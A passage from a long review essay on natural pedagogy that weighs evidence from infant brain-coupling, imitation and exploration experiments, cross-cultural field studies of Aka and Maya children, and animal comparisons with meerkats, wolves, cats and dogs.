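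The title of Zhang and colleagues' article goes further, saying that coupling "mediates" infants' choice of what to learn. A mediation analysis estimates how much the visible eyes increase coupling, and how well coupling then predicts learning among infants who saw the eyes equally well. If both links are present, the eyes may affect learning through coupling. But the researchers controlled only the glasses, so a more alert infant might follow the woman more closely and also learn more, without the first causing the second.

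This would also explain why coupling predicted learning better than the infants' own brain activity. A baby's brain activity also reflects things like hunger and the feel of the recording cap, while coupling measures the part related to the speaker. Coupling could be a good measure of how well an infant is following someone even if it isn't how she learns.

The same problem affects research on adults. *Environmental effects on inter-brain coupling*, a 2025 review, assessed seven studies and found that they generally lacked ways to separate real coupling between people from parallel responses to the same sights, sounds or tasks. A 2026 review, *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony*, describes this as a persistent challenge for the field. In *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*, Novembre and Iannetti (2021) argue that recordings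 cannot show whether synchrony helps people interact, and that researchers would have to stimulate several brains at once to find out. Stimulating babies' brains for this purpose would be hard to justify.

### Free play and ordinary speech

The effect of eye contact on coupling did not appear in a larger study of free play. Marriott Haresign, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze onsets during naturalistic infant-caregiver interaction*, recorded 55 mothers and their infants, aged about 12 months, while they played with a hand puppet. The senior researcher, Sam Wass, had also worked on the 2017 study. Coupling between infants and their own mothers was no stronger than between randomly paired infants and mothers. It was also no stronger during eye contact than at other times, and this second comparison gave moderate evidence that there was no difference.

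The sample was large enough that an effect as big as the one in 2017 would almost certainly have shown up. The team also tried an unfamiliar adult instead of the mother and cleaned the data as in 2017, but neither made a difference. Marriott Haresign and colleagues suggest that the regular beat of the nursery rhymes may have synchronized the two brains in the earlier study, with eye contact only helping to keep them synchronized. The repeated syllables in the experiment with the glasses may have provided a similar beat. If so, both results could be right, but coupling would be of little help in explaining how infants learn from ordinary conversation.

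Another study from 2023, *Communicative signals during joint attention promote neural processes of infants and caregivers*, also found no effect on synchrony. Mothers' communicative cues did strengthen mothers' and infants' brain responses to what they were looking at, so a cue can affect how an infant processes something without increasing the synchrony between her brain and her mother's.

Eye contact might instead help infants to follow the rhythm of speech. Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2023), in *Ten-month-old infants' neural tracking of naturalistic speech*, tested this in a preregistered study of 50 Dutch infants. They filmed a woman from three angles at once as she used infant-directed speech, so that she seemed to look at the infant in some videos and to one side in others but spoke the same way in all of them. They measured how consistently the infants' brain rhythms followed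 the rise and fall of her voice.

The infants' brain activity tracked both the syllables and the slower pattern of stressed syllables. Infants whose brain activity tracked the syllables more closely also said more words at 18 months, even allowing for how many they had said at ten months. The woman's gaze did not affect how closely their brain activity tracked her speech, and they watched for an average of 3.62 out of every 4 seconds in both conditions.

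This null result agrees with the 2017 study, which found that gaze affected coupling but not the tracking of sound. Çetinçelik and colleagues suggest that in the first year tracking depends mostly on the sound itself, since even sleeping newborns do it. Natural pedagogy could also explain the result. The woman used infant-directed speech throughout, and if one ostensive cue is enough, as Parise and Csibra concluded, adding eye contact would have made no difference. But by that reasoning, singing nursery rhymes to the babies should also have been enough in the 2017 study, and gaze should not have affected coupling.

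The Dutch experiment also tested whether the infants recognised words from the woman's sentences. Their brain responses showed that they did, whether or not she had been looking at them, although the responses differed somewhat between the two conditions. Infants can therefore learn something about speech without eye contact, at least when they are listening to their own language and can see the speaker's eyes.

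## How children imitate and explore after a demonstration

A brain recording can show that an infant registered a cue, but her later behavior reveals more about what she thought she was being taught. A child who has watched someone open the unfamiliar container may copy the pointless-looking squeeze or leave it out. She may try the same movements on another container, or play with the lid to see what else it does. Psychologists have tested each of these responses, mostly using lamps and toys.

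### A lamp switched on with the forehead

In a study Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1988, 14-month-olds watched a man light up a box by leaning forward and touching it with his forehead. A week later almost 70 per cent of them did the same, according to *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, while infants who had not seen him do it never used their foreheads.

In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed infants the same action but varied the adult's reason for it. In their 2002 experiment, some infants saw a woman drape a blanket loosely round her shoulders, leaving her hands free, and then switch on a lamp with her head. Others saw her pretend to be cold and hold the blanket closed from the inside, so that her hands were busy when she used her head. The infants copied the head touch much more often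 when her hands had been free. Gergely and his colleagues thought the infants were reasoning about efficiency. If the woman needs her hands to hold the blanket, she has a good reason to use her head, but that reason doesn't apply to an infant without a blanket. If her hands are free, she must have some other reason, so her method may be worth trying.

The explanation leaves open why an infant who cares about efficiency doesn't just use her hands. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), in *Beyond rational imitation*, proposed that she copies the adult's method because the adult is communicating with her. They showed 14-month-olds the head touch with or without communicative cues, and the infants copied it only when the adult had communicated with them. Otherwise they tended to light the lamp in their own way. In a second experiment, infants copied an odd action only if they could see it as a means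 to some end. *Beyond rational imitation* concludes that infants interpret practical and communicative actions in separate ways. They normally expect people to act efficiently, but will accept an inefficient method from somebody showing it to them.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket was distracting. When the woman held it closed, it covered her whole upper body, and infants may have stared at it instead of noticing what she did with her head. They first repeated the two original conditions, and 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the woman's hands were free, compared with 4 of 14 when her hands were busy.

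They then tried to remove the distraction. For another 15 infants, the woman wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up game, in which she kicked a ball instead of throwing it. The infants were used to the blanket by the time she reached the lamp, and 11 of them copied her. In a fourth condition, her hands were free but she put a red smiley face on either side of her. Eight of 15 infants copied her, which is too close to both original results to support much of a conclusion.

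The result with the familiar blanket is the bigger problem for Gergely's explanation. These infants had more time than any others to see that the woman couldn't use her hands, yet they copied her as often as if her hands had been free. A defender might reply that a woman who kicks a ball and then lights a lamp with her head seems to be playing a game of doing things without hands.

Whether or not that reply is right, the experiment does not count against the effect of communication, because in every condition the woman called the infant by name and told her to look. Most infants copied the woman unless something unusual competed for their attention. Natural pedagogy would predict roughly this result without assuming that infants reason about the blanket. All the infants also touched the lamp with their hands, so they did not use their heads merely because they couldn't think of another way.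 Attention may still explain the results of Király and colleagues if infants whom nobody addressed watched the demonstration less closely.

Another explanation, from Markus Paulus and others, is that the woman's movement might have been easier to copy when her hands were free because the infants' bodies could match it. An infant who bends down to a lamp steadies herself with her hands on the table, and in the original experiment the woman could do the same only then. But the infants who were used to the blanket copied a woman whose posture they could not match. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) adds that Paulus's own results have other explanations.

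There is much better evidence that infants copy odd actions than that they consider why someone acted oddly. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* again found that infants copied the action, but found no sign that they reasoned about why it was done that way. Infants do seem to consider who is showing them. *The development of social learning* describes an experiment in which an actor looked delighted as she peered into a container that either held a toy or was empty. When she later switched on a lamp with her forehead, infants who had seen her delighted by the empty container were more likely to use their hands instead.

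### Copying what is new

Victoria Southgate, Coralie Chevallier and Gergely Csibra ran a stricter test in *Sensitivity to communicative relevance tells young children what to imitate* (2009), changing what a demonstration meant while keeping the demonstration itself the same. They showed 18-month-olds a toy animal hopping or sliding into a toy house and then gave them a turn. An infant who put the animal straight into the house had copied the outcome but not the hopping or sliding.

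Everything in the demonstration was new to some infants. The experimenter had already told the others where the animal would end up, so the hopping was the only new information in her demonstration. This second group copied the hopping more often.

Infants copied the manner more when the adult had already told them the outcome, but a third group, who had found out the outcome for themselves, did not. If knowing the outcome simply let infants concentrate on the manner, both groups should have copied it more. So unless the third group had learned the outcome less well, the infants were keeping track of what the adult had already told them.

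This experiment provides the strongest evidence of all the imitation experiments that infants interpret a demonstration as a message. It supports Sperber's view at least as well as Csibra and Gergely's, because the infants looked for whatever the adult could be adding to what they knew, and the task did not require them to learn anything about toy animals in general.

### On purpose, by accident or for the child

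In *Preschoolers use intentional and pedagogical cues to guide inductive inferences and exploration* (2012), Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman tested whether children draw general lessons from a demonstration. Their three experiments, with 224 children in all, also fixed a weakness of many earlier comparisons. An adult who addresses a child is also acting on purpose, so a child who learns more may be responding to the adult's purpose rather than to being addressed.

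Each child saw an adult pick up paper clips with an unfamiliar magnetic object by accident, on purpose but without involving the child, or as a demonstration for the child. The child then received more objects that looked the same but were not magnetic. A child who thinks objects of this kind are magnetic should be surprised and keep trying, while a child who concludes only that the first one was magnetic should soon give up.

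Four-year-olds persisted most when the adult demonstrated the property for their benefit, even though the deliberate action had shown them the same property. Three-year-olds drew strong conclusions from both kinds of action. The younger children could apparently tell deliberate actions from accidents, but not yet whether the adult was acting for their benefit or for the adult's own ends. This fits poorly with natural pedagogy, which credits much younger infants with a readiness to generalise from what people show them. It fits more easily with Heyes's view that children learn what teaching is.

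Persistence is an imperfect measure, since a child may keep trying in order to please an adult who deliberately showed her something. Butler and Markman's follow-up, *Preschoolers use pedagogical cues to guide radical reorganization of category knowledge* (2014), is less open to that objection. Preschoolers had to decide which objects were of the same kind, and only those who had seen the magnetism demonstrated for their benefit reliably grouped objects by what they did rather than by colour or shape.

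### What taught children fail to find

Learning that an object does one thing can discourage a child from finding out what else it does. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave four- and five-year-olds at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes. Pulling one tube produced a squeak. The toy also had a hidden button that lit up a tube, a pad that played notes, and a mirror inside a pipe that showed the child's face reversed.

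In the first experiment, an adult taught one group of children about the squeaker. She said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works," and pulled the tube twice. A second group saw the same lesson, but the adult then remembered she had to write something down and hurried off. With a third group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and had made it squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. The adult then encouraged all the children to figure out how the toy worked and left them to play.

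The second experiment moved the demonstration to a table about two metres from the child. Some children overheard the adult teach another child, some overheard her teach their own parent, and others heard her remark to herself that she liked making her toy squeak. Another group received the direct lesson again.

| What the child saw | Children | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) | Share of play on the squeaker |
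|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | |
| Lesson | 25 | 4.00 | 0.72 | 68% |
| Lesson, then adult called away | 20 | 5.30 | 1.30 | 53% |
| Apparent accident | 20 | 5.90 | 1.20 | 38% |
| No demonstration | 20 | 6.15 | 1.15 | – |
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| Lesson | 16 | 3.13 | 0.50 | 52% |
| Lesson to another child | 16 | 3.94 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Lesson to the child's parent | 16 | 5.31 | 1.31 | 37% |
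| Adult playing for her own pleasure | 16 | 5.13 | 1.00 | 36% |

The taught children tried fewer things and found fewer functions, apparently because they assumed a helpful teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. Children whose teacher was called away had received the same ostensive cues but still explored widely, presumably because she might have had more to show them. Children who overheard another child's lesson explored little, although nobody had addressed them. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that direct ostensive cues are neither sufficient nor necessary for a child to treat a demonstration as teaching.

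The claim that ostensive cues are not necessary needs qualifying, because the adult did use them, but with somebody else. The experiment shows that four-year-olds can learn as bystanders, and they may have learned to do so from experience by that age. Csibra's claim that infants at first recognise only messages meant for them could still be true.

The children learned to work the squeaker equally well whether the lesson was for their parent or for an unfamiliar child, which makes it less likely that they paid less attention to the parent's lesson. The researchers suggest instead that children expect other children to know about as much as they do. A lesson for another child would then suit them too, whereas an adult might need a different one.

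The statistical tests compared the taught children with the average of the other groups, so they can't show that the other groups behaved alike. In the first experiment, those groups evidently differed in playing time. Children who saw the accident played for 133 seconds on average and those who saw no demonstration played for 206, while the taught children played for 119.

The effect has since appeared in a larger study, Zsoldos and Király's (2025) *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, which tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a new toy. On average, taught children tried 4.44 kinds of action and found 0.72 other functions, the same number as in 2011. Children whose teacher interrupted herself tried 6.16 and found 1.34. The difference in functions found was reliable when the researchers compared the taught children with a group who had played freely, but not in their main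 analysis, which used a stricter threshold.

Two more groups received no demonstration. They explored the toy until they found one of its functions, and the adult then briefly took it away. She told one group, "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and the other only "Super." When they got the toy back, the children who heard the longer comment spent 53 per cent of their time on the function they had found, about as much as the taught children spent on theirs. But they still tried 5.75 kinds of action and found 1.09 other functions on average.

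Zsoldos and Király take this to show that teaching and exploration work together. A simpler reading is that children draw conclusions from what a teacher chooses to show. An adult who comments on whatever the child happened to find hasn't chosen what to show, so the child has no reason to think that the toy does nothing else. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers replaced ten children who would not or could not find a function by themselves, which left keener explorers in the groups that explored first.

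*Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning* (Bass, Colantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports an online version that did not find the expected effect. In it, 114 children watched videos of one adult teaching a function of a virtual toy and another discovering one by accident. The children made about 18 per cent of their clicks on the taught function and 20 per cent on the accidental one, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one expected. The researchers list several possible reasons, including that the accident may not have looked accidental. Someone who films herself pressing a button, then presses it again for the camera, probably means the viewer to see it.

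### Hearing that a question is a lesson

A teacher can avoid narrowing a child's exploration by asking a question instead of giving the answer. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, four- to six-year-olds heard "What does this button do?" from either the person who had made a toy or someone who knew nothing about it. They tried more kinds of action when the maker asked. The maker obviously knew the answer, so her question could only be a prompt. The purpose of a question is harder to tell at home, where a parent who asks "Why did you put this here?" may be curious or may want the child to think about it.

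In *Prosodic Cues Support Inferences About the Question's Pedagogical Intent*, Bascandziev, Shafto and Bonawitz (2025) tested whether listeners can tell from tone of voice if a question is meant to teach. Eight people recorded 100 questions, such as "How do dolphins sleep?", as if they knew the answer and wanted to teach it, and again as if they wanted to find out. They recorded each version once for an imaginary child and once for an adult. Listeners who heard one recording at a time identified the intention correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Other English speakers were correct 66 per cent of the time with questions in Macedonian, so they can't have been relying on the words.

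Children who heard two people ask the same question found it hard to tell which one was teaching. Four-year-olds were right 49 per cent of the time, five-year-olds 54 per cent and six-year-olds 56 per cent. Adults reached only 64 per cent, even though the researchers had picked recordings that earlier listeners found easy to classify.

This teaching tone is not the same as infant-directed speech, since speakers used it with adults too. They asked teaching questions more slowly. In Macedonian, a teaching question to an adult took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 seconds otherwise. In English, their pitch also tended to rise at the end of "how" and "why" questions, where it normally falls. Bascandziev and colleagues suggest that the rise signals that the speaker already knows the answer. If so, it is better evidence that the speaker knows the answer than that they intend to teach it,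 since an examiner also knows the answer but may not be teaching.

The speakers were all developmental psychologists playing a part, and the tone was fainter in ordinary parents. The researchers had 35 parents ask their own children questions in a game, without telling the parents what the study was about. Listeners classified these questions correctly only 53 per cent of the time. When parents began by asking questions they could not answer themselves, listeners identified those questions no better than chance. A tone this faint is probably useful only in combination with other cues, such as the exaggerated movements adults make when showing babies an action.

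Wording can be a much clearer signal. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* cites work by Clegg and Legare in which children copied inefficient actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it," which describes a custom, than after hearing "this is how she always does it," which describes only one person's habit.

Children also notice when a teacher makes little effort. Bass and colleagues showed 178 children aged three to seven two teachers commenting on pupils' drawings, which the children could not see. One gave three pupils the same advice, such as to colour inside the lines, while the other told each pupil something different. Asked which teacher wasn't really thinking about the pupils, 74 per cent of the children chose the repetitive one, and 70 per cent said they would rather learn from the other. Both teachers were plainly addressing their pupils, so the children must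 also have considered whether the advice was meant for each individual pupil.

### Gestures and glances

Adults can also draw conclusions from a gesture alone, and they consider whether it was intentional. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, ran six online experiments with 231 people. A cartoon animal stood between two tables, one with a single unfamiliar object and the other with an identical object and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for "the dax." It probably wanted the different object, because it could have asked for the other kind more clearly by turning to the table that held only that object.

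In the first experiment, about 80 per cent of choices followed this reasoning, even when the animal looked or pointed without speaking. In another experiment, participants chose at random when a barrier hid the single object from the animal, which then couldn't have considered turning to it.

Bohn and Frank next gave the animal a different reason for turning. A tornado picked it up, whirled it round and dropped it facing the table with two objects, after which it asked for the dax as usual. Participants no longer made the inference, choosing the different object only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when the animal had turned by itself. The differences were smaller and not statistically reliable when the animal turned because a bell rang (59 per cent against 74) or because another animal said hello (64 against 75).

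When a tornado turns the animal, the turn is involuntary as well as uncommunicative. The bell and greeting cases are closer to incidental behaviour, because the animal turns on purpose but not to communicate. Similarly, a principal who renames files while sharing her screen does so on purpose, but not to tell viewers anything. It is unclear from these experiments whether people discount such behaviour, since each had only 30 participants. Some participants may also have thought that the bell or the second animal was drawing attention to the objects.

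Repetition can make a glance seem deliberate. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* analysed the responses of 125 adults who watched a virtual figure look at three blocks and decided whether it was asking for one or only inspecting them. On some trials the figure looked at the participant between glances at the blocks, and on some it looked at the same block before and after.

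Participants handed over a block 40 per cent of the time with neither cue, 61 per cent with only a repeated look at the same block, 77 per cent with only eye contact, and 98 per cent with both. Each cue therefore had about the same effect with or without the other. The researchers suggest that eye contact signals a readiness to communicate while the repeated look shows what is relevant, which is close to the distinction between ostensive and referential cues.

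The participants also believed at some times that a human's eye movements had produced the figure's gaze, and at other times that an AI system had. Which one they believed changed how often they handed over a block by less than two percentage points in every condition. They knew from the start that the figure might be asking for something, and they often assumed it was even without either cue. The experiment therefore shows how people weigh the cues when they are already looking for a request, not whether they would notice one while busy with something else.

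## Comparisons across cultures and species

Most of the children in the experiments described so far had parents who talked to them face to face from birth. Such a child may respond to eye contact because she was born ready to, or because she has learned that something interesting usually follows. Psychologists can try to separate these explanations by testing children with less of that experience. Comparisons with other animals test the theory's further claim that the response is special to humans and evolved for teaching.

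Neither comparison is decisive. All humans may share a habit because they all have the chance to learn it in childhood, and another species may have evolved the same habit separately.

### Gaze following on a Pacific island

Adults on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, are less likely than American parents to show a baby a new object face to face. Hernik and Broesch (2019), in *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, took a portable eye tracker to villages there and repeated the part of Senju and Csibra's experiment that used a spoken greeting. They tested 22 infants aged five to seven months. The films featured local women and the greeting "Rewuto", which means "hello" in Lenakel. Each infant saw up to 12 films with the greeting in infant-directed speech and up to 12 with it in an ordinary adult tone.

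When the woman greeted them in infant-directed speech, the infants looked longer and more often at the object she then turned to, but they showed no preference after the ordinary greeting. They watched her head about equally as it turned after both greetings, so the preference did not arise simply because the livelier greeting kept them looking. Simon Fraser University (2019), where Broesch works, announced that gaze following on Tanna was "strikingly similar" to that of babies in Britain.

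The Tanna results match those from 2008 only in part. The main measure in 2008 was where infants looked first, and on Tanna first looks were at chance after both greetings. Hernik and Broesch point out that Swedish five-month-olds have shown the same split between measures, and that over a third of their own sample was younger than six months. The difference between the two greetings was also significant only in one-tailed tests, and Hernik had co-written the reply that criticised the shivering study for relying on such tests. The p-values were 0.030 for looking time and 0.044 for the number of looks, and would be about 0.06 and 0.09 in two-tailed tests.

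The experiment also varied infant-directed speech, a cue that these infants knew well. Adults on Tanna use it, though they engage in less face-to-face play. The results therefore suggest that infants can learn to follow gaze, or be born able to, without much face-to-face contact. They can't show that infant-directed speech works on a baby who has rarely heard it. Hernik and Broesch are cautious about innateness, because infants on Tanna still have some face-to-face contact, and a little may be enough to learn from. These infants showed no obvious sign of the delay that Heyes's account predicts, but no Western infants watched the same films, so a small delay could have gone unnoticed.

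### Do all societies teach?

An inborn readiness to be taught would have been little use to our ancestors if nobody taught them. Many anthropologists think teaching is largely a Western habit. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* (Hewlett and Roulette, 2016) traces this view to Margaret Mead, who contrasted small "learning cultures", where children take the initiative, with "teaching cultures", where teachers decide what to pass on. David Lancy has since argued that even deliberate demonstration is rare in the accounts of anthropologists and historians. Barbara Rogoff describes Maya children who learn by watching adults work and joining in.

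Csibra and Gergely reply that these anthropologists compare other societies with Western schools, when they should compare them with other animals. They cite Andrew Whiten, who reported no teaching in rural Nigeria but also described caretakers showing infants how to do things and pointing out what objects were like. He saw nothing comparable in a gorilla mother. Lancy writes in his book on the Kpelle that parents do not teach directly, yet he records demonstrations, training and feedback, and quotes informants as saying, "We will teach our children our work".

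Much of this dispute is about how to define teaching, and the reply is persuasive on that point. But it sets a low standard, since even a parent who demonstrated something once a year would teach more than a gorilla does. To find out whether teaching is a regular part of infancy, researchers have to count how often it happens.

Hewlett and Roulette studied the Aka, who hunt and gather in the forests of the Congo Basin. Hunting and gathering is the oldest human way of life, so Boyette and Hewlett (2017), in *Teaching in Hunter-Gatherers*, consider such societies the best guide to the conditions in which teaching evolved. They are an imperfect guide because modern foragers, as *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* notes, have metal and dogs and often live on marginal land.

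Hewlett and Roulette counted an act as teaching if someone changed their behaviour to help an infant gain a skill or knowledge. Shouting "snake" would not count, because any learning would be a by-product of the warning. They filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each and sent the videos to Gergely to check that they were identifying natural pedagogy the way his laboratory would.

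In 10.1 hours of film, the researchers counted 169 acts of teaching. In 41 of these, or about four an hour, someone used a cue such as pointing, eye contact or the infant's name to draw the infant's attention to a skill, such as cutting with a knife or digging for yams. Two infants received no teaching of this kind, and one received it ten times. Nearly half of all the teaching episodes lasted less than three seconds, so an anthropologist taking notes on a whole camp could easily miss them. The researchers filmed mostly in the morning and late afternoon, when adults had time for their children, so the hourly average over a whole day is probably lower.

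These figures refute the claim that foragers don't teach infants, but they are weaker evidence about what the cues do. Infants copied the skill immediately after 41 per cent of the acts of natural pedagogy, and those who received more natural pedagogy also imitated more. But a baby who likes to copy may encourage adults to show her things, and ten infants are too few to conclude much. Teaching took up only about four minutes of each hour, while infants spent more than nine minutes practising skills.

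Nobody in the Aka videos used infant-directed speech, although it is one of the three cues that Csibra thinks infants are born to recognise. This is consistent with the theory, because the adults used other cues instead. But if parents can teach well without infant-directed speech, it is harder to argue that infants evolved their preference for it in order to be taught.

### Maya children who learn by watching

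Field counts record what adults do, but not how infants interpret it. *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age* (Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward, 2016) compared infants in a Yucatec Maya village in Mexico, where direct instruction is relatively rare, with infants in an American city. On one day an adult taught each infant to use some unfamiliar objects, and on another day the infant watched people use different ones.

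The Maya infants copied no more after being taught than after watching, as one would expect if infants have to learn that a lesson deserves special attention. The researchers concluded that teaching has no automatic or universal value to infants. However, the American infants did not copy more on the day they were taught either. Those who were taught first copied more over the two visits than those who watched first, perhaps because the lesson led them to treat both visits as a copying game. Because the experiment found no clear advantage of teaching even where teaching is common, finding none in the Maya village is weaker evidence about the role of culture.

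Slightly older Maya children did respond to teaching. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, used a felt toy with four hidden functions to test whether a lesson narrows exploration in two-year-olds, as it does in preschoolers. After an adult showed them how to make the toy beep, American two-year-olds spent 66 per cent of their playing time on the beeper. The figure was 48 per cent when the adult interrupted her lesson and 47 per cent when she seemed to set off the beep by accident.

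A second experiment compared 36 Maya children from five villages with 30 American children, all aged between two and three and a half. The adult either taught the child about the beeper or took a phone call and pressed the beeper twice while talking, without looking at the child. In both cultures, the taught children spent more of their time on the beeper and tried fewer kinds of action. Maya children tried 4.2 kinds on average after the lesson and 5.4 after the phone call, compared with 2.9 and 5.5 for the American children. The lesson seems to have narrowed the American children's play more, but this difference between the cultures was not reliable. Each group had fewer than 20 children, so only a large difference would have been reliable.

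Of the 17 Maya children whom the adult taught, the older half spent 85 per cent of their time on the beeper and the younger half 49 per cent. The American children showed no such trend with age. Maya adults talk to children directly more often as the children grow, so the older ones had probably had more practice at being addressed. Shneidman and colleagues call the age difference a preliminary finding because it depends on so few children.

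The two Maya studies fit Heyes's view that children learn how to respond to teaching, since being taught made no difference at 18 months and the most difference to the oldest children. The studies measured different things, though, since one tested whether children copied an action and the other whether they inferred that a toy did nothing else. The results are also compatible with the inborn sensitivity to cues that Csibra and Gergely propose, because an infant may follow a speaker's gaze at six months and still need years of experience to work out what a lesson implies but does not state.

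### Teaching without a message

Biologists cannot ask animals whether they intend to teach, so most who look for teaching in animals use a definition that Tim Caro and Marc Hauser published in 1992. Under it, an animal teaches if it changes its behaviour only when a naive individual is present, gains no immediate benefit from the change or is even left worse off, and thereby helps that individual learn something sooner than it otherwise would, or something it would never have learned.

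Meerkats meet all three conditions for teaching. Adults bring dead scorpions to the youngest pups, live ones with the sting removed to older pups, and intact live ones to the oldest. The adults judge what a pup can handle by its calls, which change with age. They give up time and food to do this, and it helps the pups learn to kill scorpions.

A meerkat pup that has learned by practising can deal with scorpions it has never met, so its knowledge is general, but the adult communicated nothing about scorpions. Csibra and Gergely contrast this with a monkey's alarm call, which does communicate, but only about a predator that is present at the time. Human parents also teach the way meerkats do. In nine of the acts that Hewlett and Roulette counted, someone handed an Aka infant a tool such as a knife or a digging stick and let her try it.

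Meerkats show that teaching can evolve without ostensive cues, so finding that people teach in every society is not enough to show that infants are born to recognise such cues. The argument that natural pedagogy is unique to humans also depends on nobody having found it in other species. A biologist can see a meerkat carrying a scorpion to a pup, but it is much harder to tell whether an animal takes a signal to be about one scorpion or all scorpions.

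### Dogs that search in the wrong place

Dogs are the most informative comparison because they respond to human signals but are not closely related to us. They seemed to outperform chimpanzees at using a person's pointing or gaze to find food, according to *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, though researchers disagree about how well apes can do. In 2009 Csibra and Gergely listed as an open question whether dogs had adapted to human teaching or were using human signals for something else.

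In *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*, Topál and colleagues (2009) gave dogs the search task in which infants keep returning to a toy's old hiding place. Dogs made this error in 75 per cent of trials when the experimenter communicated with them, 39 per cent when she did not, and 17 per cent when the hiding involved no social contact. The first two figures are close to those for infants, so the error alone is not evidence of an adaptation specific to humans.

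The researchers then looked for a difference between dogs and infants by changing the experimenter partway through. National Geographic's *Dogs and babies prone to same classic mistake* explains that infants kept applying the rule they had learned, whereas dogs seemed to tie it to the person who had taught them. Dogs may take the signals as an order from a particular person. If so, they would not treat what a person communicates as a rule that holds for everyone, as *Generalize or Personalize* (2014) puts it. But the new person may simply have broken the dogs' habit or made them watch more carefully, as a new toy might with infants.

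Human-reared wolves did not make more errors when the experimenter communicated with them. Topál and colleagues suggested that dogs and humans had evolved a similar sensitivity separately. The wolf results show that growing up with people does not produce this sensitivity in every member of the dog family. Pongrácz and Onofer (2020) gave cats, which also live with people, the same kind of search task in *Cats show an unexpected pattern of response to human ostensive cues*. The cats were not particularly drawn to places the experimenter had marked with ostensive speech.

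*Social Interaction with an "Unidentified Moving Object" Elicits A-Not-B Error* (2016) reports that dogs also make the A-not-B error after interacting with a moving object that is neither a person nor an animal. Dogs may therefore be responding to social interaction in general rather than to human teaching.

### Two reasons to go back

*Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?* (Dobos, Lugosi and Pongrácz, 2025) tested whether a dog's breeding affects how it responds to being addressed. The study compared 38 dogs of cooperative breeds, which work under close human direction (such as herding dogs and gundogs), with 37 of independent breeds, which work with little direction or out of sight (such as terriers and sled dogs).

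Each dog watched from ten metres away as an experimenter hid food or a toy behind one of two screens. The order of hiding places was A-A-B-B-A. With about half of the dogs, the experimenter called their names and said things like "Watch me" in a high, lively voice. With the others, she recited a short poem in a neutral tone. She looked at the dogs in the same way in both conditions.

The researchers reasoned that if ostensive speech only raised attention, dogs that heard it should find the reward in both places. If it taught them a rule about where to search, they should wrongly return to A on the third trial. Nearly all the dogs succeeded on the first two trials. On the third, success fell to chance in three of the four groups and stayed above chance only among the cooperative dogs that had heard the poem.

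The cooperative dogs' results suggest that ostensive speech taught them a rule. The independent dogs do not fit this pattern, because they also made the error after hearing the poem. Dobos and colleagues suggest that these dogs had lost interest, since they looked away from the experimenter for longer on the trials they got wrong. A dog that has not seen where the reward went may return to the place where it last found one, a strategy psychologists call win–stay. The two explanations predict the same mistake on the third trial but different choices later.

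| Trial | Reward hidden at | Dog that has learned "go to A" | Dog that returns to the last reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| 4 | B | A (wrong) | B (right) |
| 5 | A | A (right) | B (wrong) |

The independent dogs that heard the poem performed at chance on the third and fifth trials but not on the fourth, as win–stay predicts. The dogs that heard ostensive speech performed at chance only on the third. Their success on the fifth trial suggests that they were not relying on win–stay. But their success on the fourth shows that they gave up any rule after a single exception, and dogs that believed they had learned where rewards belong should have been harder to dissuade.

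The evidence that tone of voice mattered to cooperative dogs is also weak. One group of cooperative dogs did better than chance on the third trial and the other did not, but Dobos and colleagues report no significant difference between them. The only reliable group difference was between cooperative and independent dogs that heard the poem. Attention could also explain the error, if a lively voice drew the dogs' attention to the experimenter and away from the hiding place. The study measured how long dogs looked away from her, but that measure can't distinguish between the two explanations.

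In *Dogs' insensitivity to scaffolding behaviour in an A-not-B task* (2021), dogs learned to reach a treat through one gap and then had to use another. Pointing to the new gap or demonstrating the route did not reduce their errors, which the researchers took as support for the theory that receptivity to such help is unique to humans. But in an earlier detour experiment by Dobos and Pongrácz, cooperative breeds learned from a demonstrator, whichever tone she used, while independent breeds did not, so a study that mixes the two kinds of breed could miss the effect.

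There is good evidence that dogs inherit some of their sensitivity to people. Dobos and colleagues cite a study of eight-week-old retriever puppies in which genetic differences accounted for over 40 per cent of the variation in following a point and looking at human faces. This makes it more plausible that human infants could inherit a similar sensitivity. But people bred dogs to herd, hunt and guard, which a dog can do by attending closely to its handler, without concluding that what it is told holds for other people or places. If sensitivity to ostensive cues can evolve in dogs without a genericity bias, finding the same sensitivity in newborns is not evidence that they have the bias.

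## Formal models of a learner that infers it is being taught

Experiments with children and dogs can show that an ostensive cue changes what a learner does next, but not how large the change ought to be. Cognitive scientists and roboticists have used probability theory to work out how much a learner should conclude from an action, depending on whether it is meant as a lesson, and how much worse the learner does if it misjudges the demonstrator's purpose.

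### Choosing examples and reasoning back from them

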